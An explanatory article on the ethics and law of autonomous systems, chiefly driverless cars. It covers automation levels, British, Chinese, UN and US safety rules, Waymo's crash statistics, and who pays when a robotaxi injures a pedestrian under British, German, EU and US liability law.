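# Ethics of autonomous systems and robotics: what the law has settled and what remains open

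## What is an autonomous system, and when has law settled a moral question about it?

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions in its surroundings without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some warehouse robots and some weapons. The ethics of autonomous systems concerns how safe these machines must be, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and whether some decisions should stay with people. Legislatures and courts have settled a few of these questions, but more often they have decided only who pays for the harm and left the rest open.

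The ethics of autonomous systems and robotics differs from the ethics of artificial intelligence in general because it concerns machines that act physically. In *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) treat a robot's ability to act on objects and human bodies as the main reason it needs safeguards. On their account, the need grows with the robot's weight, its speed and how close it comes to people, so a surgical robot calls for tighter rules than a robot vacuum cleaner.

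### What makes a machine autonomous

A conventional welding arm in a car factory repeats a path that an engineer programmed. Nobody directs each movement, but the arm does not meet the definition of an autonomous system because it does not choose anything. An arm that uses a camera and software to choose which part to lift from a mixed bin barely meets it.

A robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, is a much clearer case. The passenger picks the destination, and the software decides when to brake, give way or change lanes.

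A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. In some designs, an operator watches the video and approves the target, and the drone does little more than fly itself. In others, the munition compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target and attacks without further approval. The two designs may look identical from the ground, but they differ in whether a person or the machine selects the target. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which of a machine's functions are autonomous than whether the whole machine is.

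Philosophers and engineers use "autonomous" differently. In *The accountability vacuum*, an essay about software agents, Medsker and Virmani (2026) explain that engineers mean a system can operate without a prompt at each step, while Immanuel Kant meant that a rational being can give itself moral law. They hold that no current AI system has the Kantian capacity. They also think confusing the two meanings does practical damage, because a company that attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who set the system's objectives and permissions.

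That warning is sound, but a machine that lacks moral autonomy can still do something that no particular person chose. People choose a machine's objectives without always foreseeing what it will do with them. Gless and Whalen-Bridge point out that with machine learning it may be impossible to reconstruct the path from the original algorithm to the robot's conduct.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a large engineering association, lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms. One reason is that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey users' commands, and so do not govern themselves. Another is that a car which depends on outside help for important functions is better described as cooperative. In one of the standard's examples of such help, a driverless car stops for an object in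 its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

British legislators kept the word "autonomous" and defined it narrowly. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The definition does not depend on what the machine understands or intends.

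### The SAE levels and the operational design domain

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how a human and a system divide three tasks: controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to it, and taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits (the fallback). An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, and the term applies only to Level 3 and above.

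| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human user, when asked | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
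| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, lighting and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. A level means little without knowing these conditions. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because nothing unexpected can get in their way on enclosed tracks. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical task. SAE International therefore warns against reading the levels as a ranking. Carmakers also do not always move to higher levels. Mercedes-Benz withdrew a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in January 2026 in favour of a planned Level 2 one.

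A level also reflects what the manufacturer intended. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish the level of a given feature, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep remains the person expected to take over. A legislature that attached liability to a level would therefore be attaching it partly to the maker's own description of the product. Under the British Act, a minister must instead judge whether the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which it can, which in effect makes the operational design domain a legal boundary.

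### Why the line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters in law

At Level 2 the human is still driving. Even if the system steers and brakes for an hour without a mistake, the driver must watch the road throughout, and one who looks away has neglected that job. At Level 3 the user need not supervise while the system is on, and must only be ready to take over when asked. It is hard to blame someone for missing a pedestrian when the design allowed them to look elsewhere. A legislature that permits Level 3 therefore has to decide who is responsible for the driving instead.

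Chinese legislators are deciding who is responsible when a car drives itself. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) describes a draft that had its first reading in August 2026. The manufacturer or importer would have to handle any traffic violation that occurs while the autonomous function is on. Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, connects the change to Level 3 and extends it to crashes as well as violations. Xinhua's account supports the narrower reading, in which the manufacturer or importer answers for traffic violations but does not necessarily have to compensate injured people.

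Most Chinese drivers will remain at Level 2 or below for some time. Introducing a panel discussion among Chinese lawyers in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, 郑 (2026) reported that 70.5 per cent of new cars sold in China in the first part of 2026 had Level 2 systems. The first Level 3 models were running only in designated areas. One panellist, a legal specialist at the carmaker Geely, cited repeated police warnings that no "smart driving" system then on sale to consumers amounted to automated driving.

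In Britain, the change of role affects criminal law. The UK Parliament created the category of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in an authorised vehicle and could take control but is not doing so. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. This protection ends if the car has signalled that the person must take over and the time allowed has run out. It also does not cover someone who tampers with the equipment to use the system outside its authorised conditions.

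### Four things called responsibility

Suppose a robotaxi turning at a wet junction hits a pedestrian, Anna, and breaks her leg. A taxi firm owns the car, and another company built it and wrote its software. When Anna asks who is responsible, she may mean any of four things.

She may be asking who deserves moral blame. That depends on what people knew, what they could have done and whether they had a good excuse. Perhaps nobody deserves it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

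She may want to know who has a duty to pay her medical bills and lost wages. A person can owe money without having done anything wrong, as parents sometimes do when their child breaks a window.

A criminal case is between the accused and the state, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. Gless and Whalen-Bridge note that where the law contains no strict liability offence, prosecutors must prove something like negligence or recklessness. To do that, they have to establish what caused the accident and what a careful programmer or supervisor would have done differently. Gless and Whalen-Bridge doubt that criminal law is well suited to controlling new technology, and think licensing and compensation will play a larger part.

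Finally, Anna may want an explanation. The duty to explain can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as an engineer who holds the car's records. The British Act lets ministers require the company behind a self-driving car to collect and share information, and to nominate an individual responsible for what it tells the government.

These duties can fall on four different parties, and fulfilling one does not fulfill the others. For example, Anna might receive full compensation within a month but never learn why the car turned.

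### Fault, strict and product liability

Lawyers classify the duty to pay by what the injured person has to prove. Under fault liability, Anna must show that someone failed to take reasonable care, for example that the taxi firm sent the car out knowing that one of its cameras was faulty. If the firm had maintained the car properly and had no warning of trouble, it owes her nothing, however bad her injury is.

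Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. If the law makes vehicle owners strictly liable to pedestrians, Anna only has to show that the firm's car injured her, and the firm cannot avoid paying by producing its maintenance records.

Product liability makes a manufacturer, and some others in the supply chain, liable for harm caused by a defective product. Anna would bring this claim against the company that built the car. She would have to prove that the car had a defect, such as software that misread reflections on wet tarmac, and that the defect caused the collision. In many legal systems she would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Proving a defect is still difficult, because a car can injure someone without being defective, and the evidence may be in software she cannot inspect.

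Chinese law combines all three, as the lawyer Tian Yongwei explained in the discussion that 郑 reported. Motor vehicle drivers share losses among themselves according to fault. A pedestrian who did nothing wrong recovers damages from the vehicle's side. The vehicle's side can bear up to a tenth of the loss even when it is not at fault. A manufacturer pays for a defect regardless of fault. In the typical Level 2 accident, Tian said, the driver let go of the wheel and slept, and the system failed to sound a warning it should have given. A court then decides how much each contributed to the accident and divides the damages accordingly.

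### Which rules bind

A statute binds everyone in its territory once it is in force. Statutes on automated vehicles tend to leave the detail to ministers, whose regulations are also binding.

Type approval is official certification that a vehicle model meets the rules, and nobody may lawfully sell or use the model without it. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?*, a law firm's guide, explains that a self-driving car in Britain will need type approval to be registered, in addition to its authorisation under the Act.

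A court decision binds the parties, and in common-law countries the reasoning of higher courts also binds lower ones. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Medsker and Virmani discuss, the airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$812. The order bound Air Canada but set no general rules for machines that act on a company's behalf.

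Technical standards are voluntary unless a statute, regulation or contract adopts them. SAE International describes its levels of driving automation as "technical rather than legal" and imposes no requirements through them. Standards can also change without a legislative vote. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the International Organization for Standardization publishes with the same text as SAE's standard, is already due for revision.

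Ethical guidelines are not legally binding in themselves, though they may influence designers. Non-binding rules still matter. Gless and Whalen-Bridge observe that national laws are a poor fit for products sold worldwide, and that standards and guidelines may gain agreement faster and in more countries.

### A test for "settled"

Newspapers often report that the law has "resolved" some question about driverless cars. Three checks help in judging such a report:

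1. Is there a binding rule?
2. Is the rule in force?
3. Does it answer the moral question, or only assign the cost?

A question counts as settled here only if a binding rule in force decides the moral point itself.

The Chinese draft does not settle the question, because a bill at first reading binds no one. The British Act has passed, but the official text, updated to 12 June 2026, still marked the part on authorising vehicles as not in force. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve that statement. Until a minister authorises a vehicle, there can be no user-in-charge, so the new immunity protects nobody.

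Compulsory motor insurance passes the first two checks in many countries and usually fails the third. In China, when the vehicle's side is liable, the compulsory policy pays first, then any commercial policy, and the liable person pays whatever is left. Anna can expect at least some money quickly under such a scheme. But the insurer neither drove nor designed the car, and its payment does not settle whether those who did acted wrongly, or whether the taxi firm took an unfair risk with her safety.

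Compulsory insurance also rests on a moral judgement, that an injured person should not go without help because the person who hit them is poor, and the law has settled that narrower question. The test applies to a question and a rule together, because one statute can settle one question while only attaching a financial cost to another. A legislature can also settle a question badly, and a neighbouring country can settle it the other way.

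Some questions pass all three checks. Gless and Whalen-Bridge explain that a person who deliberately uses a robot to commit a crime is guilty of it, just as if they had used a gun, even if the robot has some features of intelligence. Existing criminal law sets the penalty and also settles the moral question by attributing the wrong to the person. But some sexual offences require bodily contact between offender and victim, and it is a matter of interpretation whether a person who acts through a robot has committed them.

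## How safe must a driverless vehicle be before it may use the road?

Nobody knows how to build a driverless car that never crashes, so regulators compare the cars with human drivers and have to decide which human drivers to use. Before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland, two public bodies that advise on law reform, put forward three possible standards. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on Britain's draft safety rules, lists them: a self-driving car might have to be safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.

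### What each standard would demand

Matching the average driver is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also the easiest standard to check, since police crash records cover all drivers. A fleet could meet it despite making mistakes that no sober person would make, if it avoided enough of the crashes that impaired drivers cause.

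British criminal law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver, and anyone whose driving falls below it commits an offence. That standard assesses how a person drives, whereas a standard based on the average driver would measure how many people get hurt. The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

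The third standard is the strictest. It disregards collisions that other people cause, and someone must decide who was at fault in every crash.

The standards apply differently to the robotaxi that broke Anna's leg at a wet junction. Under the average-driver standard, an assessor would add her injury to the fleet's total, and the fleet may pass even if the car turned badly. Under the careful-driver standard, the assessor would ask whether a careful person would have made that turn at that speed. Under the third standard, a finding that the car was at fault would count as a failure, however good the rest of its record.

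Everyone who answered the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The government later proposed the careful and competent standard, which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one.

### Britain's choice

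The Act requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim allows a standard higher than that of human drivers, but the Department for Transport chose "equivalent" in its draft of June 2026.

It gave three main reasons. The careful driver is already better than the average one, a stricter British rule would depart from the international one, and the extra demands would delay cars that could prevent injuries. It added that nobody had defined a standard higher than careful and competent. That last point is weak, because the department also concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent". Better definitions may be possible. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example,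 is considering a test based on the proficiency needed to enter training as a driving examiner.

Another document in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) series summarises the 80 responses to that call for evidence. Several respondents argued that comparison with human drivers would entrench an unambitious standard, since the public expects far more of machines, as it does of railways and aircraft. There is some evidence that they are right about public opinion, as DG Cities, a research consultancy, found that holding driverless cars to a higher standard than careful human drivers could significantly increase support for them.

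The draft turns the standard into ten principles. A minister deciding whether a car can drive itself safely would have to consider whether it:

- obeys traffic law and the Highway Code
- keeps control at all times
- anticipates hazards
- adapts to road and weather conditions
- behaves predictably
- improves road safety for all
- interacts safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones
- responds safely to the emergency services
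- stays within its design limits
- suits the territory where it will operate

These mostly describe behaviour. The department reasons that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will become safer. That does not necessarily follow, because automated vehicles may introduce different risks, as the department itself warns, and a car might pass every behavioural test and still fail in a way no examiner thought to look for. Ministers will have to report on the fleet's performance every year, which should eventually show whether the department is right.

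### Why the draft contains no number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected the idea for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Risk varies between types of road, and problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures would also come too late, because a minister must authorise a vehicle before it has built up a record.

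These are good reasons not to make a number the test for authorisation, but less persuasive reasons to have no number at all. Ministers cannot report on the Act's second aim, that roads be safer than they would otherwise be, without counting something. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, supported the draft but asked for objective metrics and clear definitions.

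### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Department for Transport, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The government has not yet published a final text. Lightwood told Parliament that ministers would submit one for parliamentary approval in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

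Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring the vehicles once they were on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, objected that the draft doesn't require the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles to have any particular competence. A car that was safe when a minister authorised it may become unsafe if a garage refits a sensor badly.

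Commercial services can begin before the principles are in place. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles*, a permit scheme has allowed pilot services since May 2026, and full implementation of the Act is due in the second half of 2027. Local consent also matters, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes reducing road danger among its criteria for consenting to such services in the capital.

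### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, set out in two regulations. The first is for countries that use type approval, including Britain and EU members. The second, a global technical regulation, also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States and China.

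Both rest on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car can cope with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. It must explain how the car does this, perhaps by slowing wherever its view is blocked, and support that explanation with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including any simulator, are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

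The company also needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report on how they perform. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summary, this monitoring is meant to promote safety throughout the vehicle's life.

The regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a general standard close to Britain's. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that there is no single score to reach. According to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, Japan's representative told the Forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

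This approach is attractive because no fixed list of tests can cover everything that happens on a road, and because a manufacturer can tune its software to pass a known test. The drawback is that the manufacturer writes the safety case. Some respondents to the British call for evidence complained that safety cases would get too little independent scrutiny, and compared them unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. Others thought the goal of avoiding "unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply. The protection the rules give will therefore depend heavily on the skill and independence of the officials who read the safety cases.

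UN News expected the UN rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for the type-approval regulation, because the treaty behind it gives governments six months to object. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

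### The United States: certify first, investigate later

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can therefore meet all of them however well or badly it drives, although some states, including California, require a permit.

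A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may fail standards that assume a human driver. Its manufacturer can apply for an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025, the Department of Transportation announced that it would revise several equipment standards to suit vehicles without manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 and requiring a safety case. Revising the standards and raising the limit would make these vehicles easier to sell, but only the safety-case requirement would begin to establish how well they must drive.

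The UN rules might reach American law by another route. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. China is further along and has a national rule based on the same draft.

### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that it takes a long time to prove a driverless fleet safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, and a driverless fleet has covered *m* miles without one. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of no deaths over that distance would be *e* to the power of −*rm*, which drops to 5 per cent when *rm* is about 3. The fleet must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles without a death before anyone can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer.

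NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 303 million. Driverless vehicles therefore need more miles to prove that they are better than human drivers as human driving gets safer.

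A single death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. These figures compare the fleet only with the average driver. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, a fleet without any deaths would need about 545 million miles to show that it was safer than they are.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published far more safety data than most of its competitors. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 273 million in the calculation above, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

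For that combined category, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. Dividing 55 by 0.95 gives about 58 expected crashes for human drivers, which leaves 3 for Waymo's cars. The other rows below come from the same arithmetic and the crash counts Waymo publishes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected with average drivers | Observed | Reduction |
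|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck may have played a part. A standard 95 per cent interval around a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the top of that range, the cars would have had 85 per cent fewer serious crashes than expected, ignoring any error in the human figure.

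The method comes from peer-reviewed work, most recently a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues on Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules, including crashes that were not its fault. For human drivers, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

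They then gave more weight to the human crash figures from the places where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also counted vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a human rate per crash would make Waymo's relative crash rate look almost twice as high as it is.

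Over 56.7 million miles, the fleet had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers. The Department for Transport cites this result in its consultation paper. The later figures use the same basic method.

### How far the evidence goes

Waymo chose the benchmark, and its own researchers made the comparison. But the company publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the work, and some of its choices favour human drivers. For example, it does not adjust the human figures for serious crashes that were never reported to the police. It does adjust the figures for injuries of any severity, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

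Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which could lower their injury figures without making them any safer. Empty trips would not explain the fall in airbag deployments, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes. Because the analysis does not account for fault, the totals do not show how often the Waymo car was hit by another vehicle.

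The most serious limitation is that the miles all come from one company's cars, on streets it had mapped in advance, in five American metropolitan areas without appreciable snow. They give little information about freeways or icy roads, and almost none about another manufacturer's software. The Department for Transport similarly warns that results may differ across the industry and in Britain. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it is not a test of the version now on the road.

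A vehicle that is safer than the average driver may still be less safe than a careful one. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims are a partial substitute. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving newer cars. The second comparison still doesn't isolate careful drivers, because people with newer cars may not drive carefully.

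By a rough comparison, Waymo probably meets the careful-driver standard for serious injuries on the streets where it operates. At the pessimistic end of the range, its cars would have had about 15 per cent of the average driver's serious-injury crashes. Careful drivers would have to be at least 85 per cent safer than average to match that, which seems unlikely, although nobody has measured how much safer they are.

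A British minister still could not rely on these figures alone. The tenth draft principle calls for comparisons with similar places and with British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's benchmark comes from American roads and includes every kind of driver.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The company said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. According to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

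The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison covers only how quickly a driver starting from the same speed would have reacted once the child appeared, so it does not show whether the car was cautious enough. Critics could reply that a careful driver would have seen the school and the double-parked cars and slowed beforehand. At 10 miles per hour, a car needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 17.

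Many human drivers pass schools at 17 miles per hour or more, so the car may well have done better than average. But reasonable examiners could disagree about whether it drove as a careful person would. Under the draft British principles, a car should predict hazards and be considerate around children, so examiners would at least consider its approach as well as its braking.

### Should imperfect cars go on the road early?

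Human drivers continue to kill people while safer vehicles are kept off the road. About 36,600 people died in US traffic in 2025. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

As a simplified example, suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving now, with a death rate 10 per cent below that of human drivers. They would save about 366 lives a year. Suppose also that cars 50 per cent safer than human drivers will be ready in five years and would save about 1,830 lives a year. Starting now would save an extra 1,830 lives over the five years, but this depends on the better cars still arriving on time.

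If an early disaster led the public to reject the technology, better cars could arrive late, and each year of delay would mean about 1,460 more deaths. A delay of 15 months would cancel the benefit of starting early. The case for early release therefore depends partly on a prediction about public trust. It is also much stronger for a company with a record like Waymo's than for a newcomer whose cars might be worse than human drivers.

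Another objection would apply even if the prediction were certain. Suppose driverless cars cut deaths among car occupants from 100 to 60 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15. The total would fall from 110 to 75, but cyclists could complain that they had not agreed to the added risk and that others had been made safer by putting them in more danger. A standard based on total deaths would not take that complaint into account.

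The opposite rule, that no group's risk may rise at all, would in this example prevent 5 deaths among cyclists but lead to 40 more among car occupants. Governments also shift risk between groups whenever they redesign a junction or change a speed limit, and few people think every such change is wrong. A lasting increase in risk seems harder to defend when it falls on people who were already the most exposed and who get little of the benefit.

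The British draft falls between the two, though its wording is inconsistent. The Department for Transport writes in its explanation that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the sixth principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A minister could read that as allowing a small increase in risk for cyclists in return for a large safety gain elsewhere.

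Waymo's figures suggest that the choice may not always arise, since injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The figures do not cover children or disabled people separately, two of the groups owed particular care under the draft principles. They also leave out harm without a collision, such as when a driverless car delays an ambulance by blocking its way.

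## Who pays when an autonomous machine injures someone?

Even a fleet that is safer than careful human drivers will injure some people, and someone has to pay for their treatment and lost wages. Anna, the pedestrian whose leg a robotaxi broke at a wet junction, would make a different claim under each of four sets of rules. As before, a taxi firm owns the car, and another company built it and wrote its software.

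| Rules | Whom Anna claims against | What she must prove, besides her injury | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | The manufacturer, if the insurer can prove its liability |
| Germany | The car's keeper and its insurer | The car injured her while in operation | The manufacturer, on the same condition |
| EU directive | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury | The manufacturer or a supplier |
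| United States | The taxi firm, the manufacturer or both | Carelessness or a defect | Often each party, according to its share of fault |

The EU directive operates alongside national traffic law, so in Germany Anna could use both.

### Britain: the insurer pays, then recovers

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, Anna would claim against the taxi firm's insurer. She would have to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If she stepped out without looking, a court could reduce her compensation. If her damages were £40,000 and the court found her 25 per cent responsible, she would receive £30,000.

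The insurer has few ways to avoid paying Anna. It may refuse a policyholder's own injury claim if the policyholder skipped a software update that they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay her, but can then try to recover the money from the policyholder.

After paying Anna, the insurer can pursue anyone else who is liable for the accident under ordinary negligence or product liability law, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains. The insurer, rather than Anna, must then prove that the software was defective or that a company was careless, and it has lawyers and engineers to help. If it fails, it bears the loss and probably passes it on through higher premiums.

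Recovery may be difficult because British product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly treat standalone software as a product. The 2018 Act's insurer-first scheme covers only Great Britain, but Northern Ireland must implement the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

The insurer's duty has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that ministers have recognised as self-driving. They cannot yet authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act.

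### Germany: the keeper is strictly liable

German law starts with the vehicle's keeper, the person or firm that runs it at its own expense and controls its use. The robotaxi's keeper is the taxi firm. The keeper is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, and ACE (2023), a German motoring club, notes that autonomous functions do not remove this liability. The keeper can avoid it by proving force majeure, an extraordinary external event, but a software failure does not qualify. Anna can claim directly from the firm's compulsory insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

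The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026) treats the driver's liability separately because it depends on fault. At Level 3, the person who switches the system on still counts as the driver but can avoid liability by showing that they were not careless, whereas the robotaxi has no driver.

Germany caps strict liability for ordinary cars at €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. German legislators doubled both caps for accidents that happen while an automated system is driving. The caps do not apply to fault liability, so the victims of a careless human driver can claim any excess from that driver. When nobody is driving, there may be no such person to claim from, which is a good reason for the higher caps. Damages for Anna's broken leg would be far below the cap, but damages for a collision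 with a full bus might approach it.

The keeper's strict liability also covers ordinary cars, so Anna can bring this claim without knowing whether a person or a computer was driving. In Britain, a pedestrian hit by a human driver normally has to prove that the driver was careless, so which claim she can bring there may depend on whether the recorded crash data shows that a person was driving.

### The EU directive: software as a product

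From 9 December 2026, Anna may also be able to sue the manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985. Liability is strict under both, but the new directive expressly covers software, whether the customer installs it, buys it inside a device or uses it over the internet (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If a separate supplier had written the robotaxi's software, Anna could sue that supplier as well. Open-source software developed or supplied outside any business is exempt.

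Under the old directive, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than a car whose software changes every month. Under the new directive, manufacturers remain responsible for defects that come from software they still control. They can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one that was needed for safety. If the robotaxi's manufacturer learned in March that its software misread wet tarmac, and had still not sent out a correction when the car hit Anna in June, it could not defend itself by showing that the car met the standards of the day when it left the factory.

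Some machines also keep learning after their release. A court must consider this ability when it decides whether a product is defective. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. So a company could not avoid paying Anna by arguing that the car had learned to turn that way on its own.

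#### Evidence and presumptions

Once Anna has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, so unexplained sensor logs might not be enough. The Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes further than Belgium's existing law.

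The court must presume that the car was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm

If Anna establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link, or both, even after disclosure, Anna need only show that what she cannot prove is likely, and the court will presume it. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

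The presumptions would help Anna but would not guarantee that she wins. A car that drives into a wall on an empty road has obviously malfunctioned, but one that hits a pedestrian in the rain may have done so even though its software worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect. Anna is worse off under the directive than under the British and German traffic rules, which don't require her to discuss the software at all.

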